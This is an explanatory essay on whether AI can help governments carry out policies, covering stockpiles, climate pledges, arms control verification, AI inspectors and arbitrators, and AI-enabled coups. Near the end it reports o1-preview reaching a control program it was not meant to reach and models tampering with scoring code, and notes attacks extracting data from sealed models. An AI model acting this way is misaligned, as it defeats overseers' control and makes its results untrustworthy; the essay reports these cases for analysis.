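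A country that pays for a stockpile gets most of the benefit, but the officials who fund it get little credit. In 2009 the United States handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during a flu pandemic. It had replaced few of them by the time COVID-19 arrived, although they cost roughly a dollar each. Cutting the price to ten cents would probably not have changed that.

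Existing coal plants pose a harder problem because their owners have already paid to build them. Suppose power costs $75 per megawatt-hour from a new coal plant, $60 from solar panels with batteries, and $35 from an old coal plant that only has to cover fuel and staff. A company that needs a new plant would choose solar, but old coal plants would keep running. If solar with batteries fell to $30, customers would gain from closing the old plant, but its owner would lose a working asset and might ask the government for protection. Many Asian coal plants also have long contracts that pay them even when idle. The Energy Transitions Commission considers retiring these plants a growing part of the challenge. Cheap solar helps because the savings leave more money to compensate the owners.

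China shows that cheap wind and solar power doesn't automatically displace coal. Its emissions have been roughly flat since March 2024, but they rose 2% in the first quarter of 2026 because more wind and solar power went to waste, according to Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026). They fell again in the second quarter.

In arms control, the safer option is often already cheaper. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that US nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Washington and Moscow could both save money by agreeing to smaller arsenals, but each fears that the other would cheat or that China would catch up. Better ways of checking compliance might reduce that fear, but making warheads cheaper to build or dismantle would not.

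Cheaper technology can also make weapons easier to build. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. The work cost about $100,000. The researchers wanted to develop a safer vaccine, but a similar method might recreate smallpox. If AI and cheaper DNA cut the cost to $10,000 and reduced the skill required, vaccine research would benefit, but many more people could also attempt something dangerous. Screening DNA orders would matter more, but suppliers would still earn nothing by turning customers away.

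## Why do adopted policies fail, and could AI carry them out?

If a law required DNA suppliers to turn away dangerous customers, an agency would have to certify the suppliers, place test orders to catch careless ones, and take violators to court. Governments vary widely in how well they do such work, even when nobody opposes it. For *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), the economist Alberto Chong and three colleagues mailed ten letters to made-up business addresses in each of 159 countries. An international postal convention requires post offices to return such letters. About 60% came back, after more than six months on average. Returning letters faces no organized opposition, so the missing 40% mostly reflect weak state capacity.

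### Seventy agreements in Oakland

*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published 1973) is the classic account of this kind of failure. In 1966 a US federal agency promised about $23 million to Oakland, California, for projects that included an aircraft hangar and a terminal, hoping to create permanent jobs for members of minorities. After several years almost nothing had happened, even though the money was available, local officials were in favour and there was little conflict (O'Toole, *The EDA in Oakland*, 2011).

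Pressman and Wildavsky traced the failure to ordinary causes. The hangar and terminal needed 70 separate agreements from many offices, and each one had to hold after the officials had made it. If every agreement has the same chance p, and none affects the others, all 70 succeed with probability p^70. The right-hand column of this table shows what happens if the planners can try each step twice:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All 70 steps, one try each | All 70 steps, up to two tries each |
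|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |
| 80% | Almost zero | 6% |

Many government programmes work, though this arithmetic implies that hardly any should. The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials ask again after a refusal, as in the right-hand column. They also bundle steps together. If planners settled the 70 agreements in seven meetings, ten at a time, and each meeting had a 95% chance of success, the project would succeed 70% of the time. Early agreements can also make later ones easier. If the first office has a 5% chance of refusing, and each agreement cuts the next office's chance of refusing by a tenth, the project succeeds about 60% of the time.

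Alexander (1989) was harsher in *Improbable Implementation*, finding no evidence for the probabilities that Pressman and Wildavsky used and concluding that their model fits only one special case. The table is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting whether a programme will succeed.

Cheap AI labour could help planners resubmit rejected applications. Offices often turn down an application because a form is missing, a deadline has passed or nobody answered a question. A planner with 70 rejected applications to chase will drop some. An AI could find the missing form, resubmit the application the same afternoon and remind the office every week.

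But the 84% figure holds only if the second attempt is independent of the first, and it won't be if the official said no because she opposes the project. Suppose that 67 of the 70 steps are routine, with a 95% chance each, and the other three depend on people with real objections, who each have a 50% chance of agreeing and never change their minds. With one try at each step, the project succeeds 0.4% of the time. With two tries at each routine step, it succeeds about 11% of the time. Even a perfect assistant could not raise that above 12.5%, the chance that all three objectors agree.

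### Outbreak rules and preparedness scores

The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. Governments agreed to have the necessary laboratories, trained staff and plans by June 2012. By late 2014, after an extension, 64 countries told the WHO they had them. Another 81 asked for more time and 48 did not reply. Ebola was then spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where weak surveillance had let it go unrecognised for about three months.

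Countries also break rules that they are able to follow. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website, not from a notification by the Chinese government. Even with better laboratories, governments would have a reason to hesitate to report outbreaks, because other countries often respond with travel bans, as dozens did during the Ebola epidemic against the WHO's advice.

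At first sight, preparedness scores predicted little about COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, which two American research centres published in October 2019, ranked the United States first of 195 countries. More than a million Americans then died of the disease. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, found that infection rates had no meaningful link with such scores but did have one with trust. The researchers calculated that if every country had had at least as much trust between its people as Denmark, the world might have had 40% fewer infections, assuming that trust itself was the cause.

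Jorge Ledesma and colleagues disputed part of this in 2023. Countries with good health systems count their dead more completely and have older populations, so raw figures make them look worse. After adjusting for both, they found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, though the United States still did much worse than its score implied. The scores probably do reflect real capacity, but they can't show whether a president will use it.

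Governments can also earn high scores for paperwork. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this *isomorphic mimicry*, in which a state copies the form of a working agency without its function, as a harmless snake copies the markings of a venomous one. Donors ask for a law, a commission or a plan, and governments supply it because the money depends on it. Uganda once scored 99 out of 100 for its anti-corruption laws, but corruption there remained widespread.

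AI makes it easier for governments to look capable without being capable. A health ministry with no working laboratory could use it to produce an excellent 300-page pandemic plan, an organisation chart and a training manual within a week. Anyone who scores countries by their documents would record a great improvement. Donors would learn more from a practical test, such as sending an unannounced sample for the ministry to identify within two days.

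France kept its pandemic plans, but its stockpile of surgical masks fell from more than a billion around 2009 to 117 million in March 2020. In 2018, officials learned that most of the remaining masks were unusable, and they ordered only about 100 million replacements. Software that tracked expiry dates would not have helped then, because officials already knew about the problem. It might have helped earlier by prompting someone to replace a tenth of the masks every year, which would have spread out the cost.

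Discovering a vaccine also leaves much of the work undone. In *Day After an AIDS Vaccine is Discovered*, Levin expected that timid institutions and long conflicts would delay such a vaccine, and that companies might protect themselves by publicly stressing its risks. COVID-19 partly proved him right. The US government aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached fewer than 3 million, because local health departments had little money or staff for the job. By April 2021 Americans were getting more than 3 million doses a day, which shows that state capacity can grow in months when a government pays for it and treats it as urgent.

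### How much warming would keeping promises prevent?

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projects in its 2026 *Emissions Gap Report* that warming will reach 2.8°C by 2100 if current policies continue, and 2.6°C if governments fully carry out their climate pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If governments also met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) independently estimates 2.7°C, 2.6°C and 2.1°C for the same three scenarios.

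Carrying out the current pledges in full would prevent only 0.1°C to 0.2°C of warming. The larger problem is that the pledges are too small. UNEP calculates that emissions must fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035 to keep peak warming at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, but the pledges would cut them by 11% to 15%. An AI that carried out every pledge on time would still leave about two-thirds of the necessary cut undone.

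Some pledges are so weak that a government can keep them without trying. Only six members of the G20, a group of large economies, are likely to meet their 2030 emissions targets under current policies. One is India, but its target limits emissions relative to the size of its economy, so its total emissions can still rise.

The gap between pledges and policies has narrowed since 2025, when it was 0.3°C to 0.5°C by the figures in UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). It narrowed because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP took the US pledge out of its calculations, so the US shortfall no longer counts. New pledges had a negligible effect on the warming outlook, according to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026).

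Policies cut emissions when governments carry them out. UNEP's review of more than 220 evaluations found that electricity policies cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with having no such policy, and carbon prices by 5% to 13%.

Faster administration could help most with connecting power stations to the grid. At the end of 2024, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts were waiting for connections in the United States, nearly twice the capacity of all existing US power stations. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13% of the capacity in applications made between 2000 and 2019 had been built. Each application needs an engineering study, and when one developer withdraws, engineers often have to redo the studies for others. In April 2025 PJM, which runs the largest US grid, announced that it would use Google's AI tools to process applications faster.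 The tools could well shorten the studies, but utilities would still need transformers, which can take years to arrive, and permission to build the lines.

### Chemical weapons, eleven years late

Russia and the United States both kept an arms control promise, but years late. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gave members until April 2007 to destroy their declared stocks, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

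The US government wanted to destroy its chemical weapons. In the mid-1980s, Congress ordered the army to dispose of most of the stockpile by 1994, at an expected cost of about $2 billion. The final bill was around $40 billion. The army planned to burn the weapons, but people living near the depots feared toxic smoke. In 1996 Congress told the army to look for alternatives, and depots in Kentucky and Colorado eventually got plants that neutralised the chemicals with water or other liquids. Each plant needed state permits. Some of the mustard agent in Kentucky had turned solid inside its shells, so engineers needed another method for those shells.

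A superhuman chemist might have designed the neutralisation plants years earlier, which could also have settled the argument with the residents. In this case, carrying out the policy better was partly a matter of having better technology. Contractors would still have had to build the plants and handle leaking rockets, and nobody would have wanted them to rush.

Cheating on the same convention is a different problem from delay, because both governments accused of it were able to comply. In March 2018, six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors later held its air force responsible for further attacks.

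### What AI has done in government offices

The evidence so far comes mostly from chatbots that help officials with documents. The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 officials in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade tested Copilot more closely. Users wrote summaries and emails faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department's evaluation, published in 2025, found no robust evidence that productivity had improved.

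Even a small saving could matter a great deal in an overloaded office, though. Suppose an office can process 10 permits a week and receives 9.5. In the standard model of a queue, where applications arrive at random, an application takes on average

1 / (10 − 9.5) = 2 weeks

Saving 26 minutes a day raises the office's capacity by about 6%, to 10.6 permits a week. The average time falls to 1 / (10.6 − 9.5), or about 0.9 weeks, less than half what it was. The gain disappears if the minister cuts the staff by 6%, or if applicants use AI to send 10.1 applications a week instead of 9.5.

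AI tools have also improved work outside offices. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, tested a system that warned clinicians when it detected a likely mistake. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and the study did not find a significant difference in patients' outcomes. The clinics also had staff, medicines and electronic records before the test, which many public clinics lack.

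The failures mostly happened where nobody checked the output. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a report to an Australian government department. The firm had used AI for the report, which contained invented references. That year a member of the Trump administration's cost-cutting team built an AI tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found that the tool read only the first few pages of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

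These tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer agents can work through a whole case file without help, so the savings are probably larger now. Several limits do not depend on the model:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Procurement | In February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, and the company sued |
| Legal authority | Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used a simple formula to demand welfare repayments that the law did not allow, and the government had to repay or cancel more than A$1.7 billion |
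| Data | A committee of British MPs reported in 2025 that about 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated |
| Staff | A clerk or inspector still has to visit the laboratory, and a named official usually has to sign |
| Physical supply | In early 2020 factories could not make enough of the filter fabric for masks |

An AI agent could help with the data, for instance by copying records out of an old system overnight, and could draft the legal order an agency needs. Whether a government should also let it sign the order is a question of authority rather than capacity.

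### Cannot or will not?

A government that would carry out a policy if doing so were instant and free lacks the capacity, and AI might help. If the government would still decline, the obstacle is political, even if the failure looks like bad management.

The United States would currently fail this test on climate policy. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The administration has ordered coal plants to stay open longer than their owners planned and relaxed fuel-efficiency standards, as Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) describes. Officials are effectively carrying out a policy, but its aim is not to cut emissions.

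Many cases are harder to classify, because governments also choose how much capacity to have. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would shrink from 82,000 staff to 62,000, with 2,400 of the cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which tracks outbreaks. If the agency misses an outbreak, a later inquiry may find that it had too few epidemiologists and recommend better software, even though the government chose to cut staff. The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with nearly 190 members, has had only three or four staff for most of its existence. The members could afford a larger office, but some of them do not want it to do more.

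Technology that exposes a failure does not by itself make anyone correct it. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, a charity gave nurses at public clinics machines that stamped the date and time, so that the health administration could cut the pay of absent nurses. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster report that attendance at first roughly doubled. Supervisors then excused more and more absences, and after 16 months the monitored nurses came to work no more often than the others, even though the machines had worked throughout. A camera with face recognition would have recorded the absences more accurately, but the same supervisors would have excused them.

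## Could AI remove the obstacles by doing more than advising?

The machines in Rajasthan recorded the nurses' absences correctly, but supervisors decided what to do about them. If the machines had also paid the nurses, and nobody could have overridden them, the nurses would have lost money for each absence. This suggests the strongest argument against the thesis that AI leaves the political obstacles in place. An AI that only advises depends on people who may ignore it, but one that inspects, enforces or negotiates could change what those people gain by refusing to act.

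### An inspector that keeps secrets

Some agreements fail because neither side can check on the other without learning things it has no right to know. For example, the US objected to biological weapons inspections partly because they could expose trade secrets. *Structured transparency* means releasing only the answer to an agreed question. This is hard to arrange with human inspectors, who can't forget what they have seen.

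Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, suggests in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) using AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how such an inspector might work. Suppose country B wants to know whether country A has stopped work on a banned pathogen. The two countries jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads A's laboratory records and purchase orders, and asks for any that seem to be missing. It then tells both countries its conclusion, how complete its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operator then deletes A's data. Forethought considers this one of its harder proposals to build, because the most useful versions would have to be extremely reliable.

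The auditor wouldn't need to catch every violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point about a filter that checks whether a country is using AI in ways a treaty forbids. If the filter had only a 5% chance of catching each forbidden request, but a serious violation took 100 requests, it would catch at least one 99% of the time.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype of the sealed system that Shumailov and colleagues proposed the year before. The prototype ran small language models inside a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. Two banks could use such a system to learn which kinds of fraud both had found, without showing each other any accounts.

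Despite the seal, attackers could trick the models into revealing the data in their answers, succeeding 49% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist and had another model check every answer, which cut the rate to between 0% and 4%. But even at a 1% success rate, an inspector who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of learning a secret. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a Chinese weapons laboratory is unlikely to trust an American manufacturer.

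### Checking a warhead without seeing it

A country that dismantles a warhead under inspection has to convince the inspector that the warhead is real, since otherwise it could dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. But the inspector must not learn the design, which could help her country build better bombs. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), the inspector learns only whether the object is genuine in the ideal procedure.

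Inspectors have solved easier versions of this problem. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron detectors to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s that looked the same from outside (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026). But according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another state.

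One solution is an *information barrier*, a machine that takes the secret measurements and shows only a yes or a no. Both sides then have to trust the machine. The owner worries that it stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to show a yes. Kowitt and colleagues explain that neither can rule out these problems by examining the machine, because a modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to show. An AI inspector would run on such chips, and nobody can fully interpret its neural network either.

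Many methods also compare each warhead with a *template*, a warhead that both sides accept as real. The inspector needs a reason to believe the template is real, such as having picked it at random from a deployed missile.

A team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has designed an AI inspector that doesn't need a template. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, start from an idea in cryptography called a *zero-knowledge proof*. For example, suppose a ring-shaped tunnel has a locked door at the far end, and a man claims to know the password that opens it. He enters by the left or right branch while the inspector looks away, and she then calls out the branch he must return by. A bluffer will succeed half the time in each round, so he has one chance in 65,536 of passing 16 rounds. If the man passes them all, the inspector is convinced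 that he knows the password, but she still doesn't know it herself.

In the simulated inspection, a neutron source makes uranium atoms in the warhead split and release more neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the owner has plugged in a secret, random pattern that hides the warhead's shape. Behind the wall, 1,024 detectors count the neutrons, and a neural network predicts from the counts whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction. The simulated fakes included one with uranium enriched to 49% instead of 96%, and one with 4 of its 12 kilograms of uranium missing. Before a real inspection, the two countries would train the network together and seal it.

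The network does not check the warhead's design, which keeps the design secret but creates a loophole. It is meant to accept loose uranium of the right mass and enrichment as a warhead, so a country with spare uranium could hand that over and keep the weapon. The training data are also a problem, because the other country can't be allowed to see real designs, and a network trained on simplified public ones may misjudge real warheads.

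The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* reported in May 2025 that the project had completed only its first step. Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads* lists the remaining steps as getting military approval and persuading sceptical countries such as the United States.

Other researchers have avoided AI and even computers. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues tested a neutron camera that checks whether two objects match without revealing their shape (*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, 2025). In twenty laboratory trials, it detected mismatched objects about as often as the team's model predicted. Kowitt and colleagues built a circuit from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. It counts neutrons only during short periods that the two sides have agreed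 on. It clearly distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium, but they have not yet tested it on plutonium or on fakes with the wrong shape.

Both sides could also check such a circuit by destroying copies of it. The inspector brings ten copies, and the owner takes eight apart at random and leaves two for the inspection. If the inspector had tampered with two, the owner would miss both only if those were the two left, a chance of 1 in 45.

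A superhuman AI might therefore be more useful designing a simple device than acting as the inspector. People could check 500 parts themselves without having to trust the AI that chose them.

### Who lets the inspector in?

Countries have to agree to these inspections, and many have refused. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control agreements during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts.

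Technology got around some of the Soviet objections. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and the two superpowers agreed to limit their missiles without sending inspectors. On-site inspections came only after Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them in the 1980s, which was mainly a political change. An AI could likewise help by analyzing satellite images and shipping records without anyone's permission, but it would need a government's consent to use its secret files.

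An inspector that can't leak would at least make it less risky for governments to consent to inspection. It would also remove an excuse for refusing, so a government that still refused would look more like it was cheating. But the history of the nuclear test ban suggests that some opponents would find another objection.

### Promises that enforce themselves

Verification doesn't help much if nobody punishes cheating. Barrett doubted that countries would carry out threats that would also hurt them, but an automatic penalty wouldn't depend on their willingness to act.

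In the 100-country example, a country is 2.5 better off not cutting its emissions, whatever the others do. Suppose each country deposits 3 with an AI system that keeps the money if the country fails to cut. Not cutting now leaves a country 0.5 worse off than cutting, so every country that has paid a deposit will cut.

Countries could still refuse to pay the deposit. They could solve this with a conditional promise, in which the scheme starts only once all 100 have paid. Each government then chooses between a gain of 96.5 and a gain of zero, so all of them should pay. But the condition also lets any country stop the scheme, for any reason. If the scheme needed only 99 countries, one could stay out and gain 99 while the members gained 95.5, so each would want to be the one outside. Automatic enforcement can therefore bind only the countries that choose to join.

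Forethought describes an AI arbitrator that could run such a scheme. It would confirm with both sides what their contract means, collect evidence and hear their arguments. It would then explain its ruling and release or withhold the money. The losing side could pay for a human review or go to court. Forethought concedes that AI systems may not yet have the judgement for high-stakes cases and can't reliably resolve conflicting evidence about events in the physical world.

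Someone also has to hold the deposits where the depositors can't take them back. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. The freeze shows that money held abroad can be withheld as a penalty, but it also gives other governments a reason not to keep theirs there.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding research on these tools through a programme of nearly £50 million. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes AI agents that could use cryptography or secure chips to prove that they have bound themselves to a future action or deleted what they learned. ARIA says the programme includes a small test economy, due to open in early 2027, in which AI agents will trade, operate machines and sell real products. Until such tests happen, there is little evidence that these promises would survive a determined attack.

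If AI could make promises binding, it could make threats binding too. Forethought warns of a race to extort concessions by credibly threatening harm. A country could hand control of its missiles to an AI with irreversible orders to attack unless a neighbour gave up territory. If the neighbour did the same at the same time, both would be committed to a war that neither wanted. Rules that nobody can change could also commit later generations to a mistake.

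### Delegates for citizens and states

An AI delegate could do much of the political work that diffuse beneficiaries have no time for. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, published by Free Systems, the political economist Andrew Hall imagines delegates that follow council meetings, file comments on new rules and suggest how to vote. By "political superintelligence" he means tools that help people understand and contest politics. He doesn't expect these tools to settle conflicts of values.

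Hall's own experiments show how far delegates have to go:

| Experiment or finding | Result | Problem for a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents did repetitive, grinding work | More of them began to talk like aggrieved Marxists | Its stated views may drift from its client's |
| An AI recommended how to vote on shareholder proposals | It matched professional advisers well, but small changes in wording reversed its advice | Opponents can write proposals to fool it |
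| Agents with different goals governed themselves | Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance | Delegates can get stuck in procedure, as people do |
| Models advised left-wing voters in Japan | They recommended the Communist Party, apparently because its website was easier to read than newspapers | Groups that publish the most can sway it |

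These are early experiments with agents that companies keep improving, and Hall regards the problems as solvable. The Japanese result is the most worrying for prevention, because fuel companies can easily afford to publish a lot. Hall also points out that AI companies control the agents. A citizen might not be able to rely on her delegate to help her complain about the company behind it.

A more basic limitation of delegates for states is that a faithful one would pursue its government's goals. India's delegate would reject the nuclear test ban for the same reasons as India's diplomats. The delegate would help only if the diplomats had missed a deal that India would accept.

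### Collusion, control and disobedience

Treaties and cartels are both vulnerable to members who gain by cheating in secret. An AI that catches a country hiding emissions could also catch an oil company selling more than its cartel allows. A confidential AI negotiator would also reduce the risk that informers expose a coup plot. Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible uses of such tools. It still favours developing some of them, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against such groups and because it expects someone to build them anyway.

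The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* that truly malicious people are uncommon, so better coordination should usually do more good than harm. That may be true of most agreements, but it is less reassuring about pandemics, because one malicious group could be enough to cause one.

Whoever runs the inspectors and arbitrators would gain power too. An operator that could read every country's secrets, or alter a ruling without anyone noticing, would be a tempting target for spies and governments. Splitting control among rivals would make abuse harder, but it would also let each of them stop the system.

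The system itself might also exceed its authority. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model, o1-preview, found a misconfigured control program that it wasn't meant to reach and used it to start a new copy of the target that displayed the answer. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that some leading models had tampered with the code that scored their work.

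An arms inspector that behaved this way might break into a weapons laboratory to check its owner's claims. Even if it found evidence of cheating, the break-in could end the treaty.

### Overruling those who hold vetoes

Political obstacles would also disappear if one group with far better AI than anyone else could disarm its rivals or ignore them. It could order DNA screening everywhere, close coal plants and dismantle other countries' arsenals without their consent. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could replace these people with systems loyal to a few leaders.

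The idea of forcing prevention on the world is older than AI. When only the United States had atomic bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that it should threaten war, if necessary, to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues more generally that if a new technology made it easy for almost anyone to destroy a city, civilisation might survive only with very effective policing and strong global governance. If he is right, keeping power divided could also lead to catastrophe.

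But an attempt to seize control could start the war its supporters wanted to prevent. A nuclear-armed government that expected to lose its independence permanently would have a reason to strike first, as a country facing a fast-arming rival does in Fearon's theory of war.

Success would be dangerous too, because nobody could remove the new rulers or make them correct a mistake. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that had forced farmers into communes. Mao Zedong dismissed him and continued the campaign, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

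Many people would regard permanent rule by one group as a catastrophe even if it prevented every war and pandemic. Billions of people would lose any say in how they lived, and their descendants might never get it back. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe because, like extinction, it would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

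With invented numbers, suppose the world has a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, and that a group could cut this to 2% by taking control. The attempt has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophic war, and if it succeeds, a 30% chance of ending in lasting tyranny. The total risk is then

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 45%

Even if the chances of war and tyranny were only 5% each, the total risk would be about 12%, still worse than not trying. The calculation treats tyranny as equal in badness to the catastrophe. Someone who thought tyranny much less bad could reach the opposite conclusion, especially if they expected to be among the rulers.

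## Is work on these risks still worthwhile if advanced AI is near?

Many people who expect advanced AI soon hope it will solve these problems without anyone seizing control or overriding other people's vetoes. If that happens within a few years, the people now negotiating warhead limits or stockpiling masks may be wasting their effort.

Albert (2025) raised this question in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, which was addressed to followers of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Albert argued that anyone who expects a superintelligence that shares human values should expect it to solve problems such as pandemics and global poverty, and that more money should therefore go to *alignment*, the work of making sure AI does share those values.

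One reader answered that even if AI were certain to eradicate all diseases in five years, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them. Another expected AI to extend the power of states and corporations, which would then decide whether to use it on moral problems. A third pointed out that much of the movement already agreed with Albert. Will MacAskill, one of its founders, and 80,000 Hours had made advanced AI their main focus.

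### Three versions of the claim

In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (July 2025), Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at the research organisation Rethink Priorities examine three versions of the claim:

- Aligned superintelligent AI will solve the other problems.
- Misaligned AI will kill everyone or do something equally bad, so nothing else matters.
- AI will change the world so much that current plans will be obsolete, so it is better to save money and wait.

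One reply to the argument from doom is that a nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, yet few people think everyone should drop everything else to prevent one. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should value other work about 10% less, because it still matters in the other 90% of cases.

Waiting can also do harm, because experts leave a field when its funding stops, and there may be nobody left to run an outbreak network when the money returns. Predictions of total transformation can also be wrong. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy remained important.

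Clatterbuck and her co-author ask people who expect AI to solve everything to explain how it would do so. They suggest asking how many separate things must go right for a project to succeed, whether AI is good at each of them, whether AI would also help the project's opponents, and how soon the project would produce results. For example, AI can help find new malaria drugs, and no industry profits from malaria. Factory farming is different because the companies that profit from it will also have AI to protect it.

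Carbon pricing and arms control are more like factory farming, since fuel companies and rival governments will have equally good advisers. Pandemic preparedness falls in between, because it has few organised opponents, but someone who wants to build a pathogen can use AI too.

Good inventions can also fail for political reasons. HIV treatments work very well, but in 2025 the United States cut much of the funding that delivered them in poor countries. Clatterbuck and her co-author cite an estimate of 14 million deaths by 2030 from US foreign aid cuts as a whole. An aligned AI might also obey the laws that stand in its way, and people would then have to campaign to change them, much as they do now.

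Clatterbuck and her co-author hold a view closer to the moderate thesis about AI advice than to the strong one. They allow that a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to change a country's politics, but they think relying on that would be risky.

### Undercut or outweighed?

Several readers thought that Clatterbuck and her co-author had answered the wrong question. AI *undercuts* a programme if it makes the programme useless or nearly useless. But work on AI can also *outweigh* the programme by doing more good with the same money, even if the programme works as well as ever. One reader agreed that lots of other work looks about as valuable as before, but found it very plausible that AI work is almost always more important.

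Another reader proposed a weaker claim, that AI might reduce the value of other work by 50% to 90%. Even if a cause kept 30% of its value, the loss could justify moving a lot of its money to AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that €1 million does 10 units of good if spent on a nuclear programme and 5 if spent on AI safety. If the prospect of AI reduces the nuclear programme's value by 40%, the programme still does 6 units of good and remains the better choice. If the reduction is 72%, it does only 2.8 units, and AI safety is better. But if the AI safety project does 50 units of good, it is the better choice with or without the reduction.

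Clatterbuck accepted that the prospect of AI takes "chunks" out of the value of many projects. But she rejected a standard discount because AI might also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions people make now. She also doubted that AI work is always more valuable than the alternatives, since some large climate projects could do a lot of good in areas where AI may not help much.

The value of AI safety work depends partly on how dangerous AI is. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These figures leave out disasters that humanity would recover from, so a war that killed a billion people might not count. The gap between AI and nuclear war is much smaller for anyone who also wants to prevent those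 deaths. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts that an AI catastrophe is likely may make other causes, including climate change, relatively more attractive.

Even if AI is the largest risk, an extra euro may do little to reduce it. One reader told Albert that spending their money or time on AI would have no expected effect, but that they could do some good in global health. Albert had no good answer for the average person, beyond suggesting steps such as a career in AI policy.

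### How much value remains?

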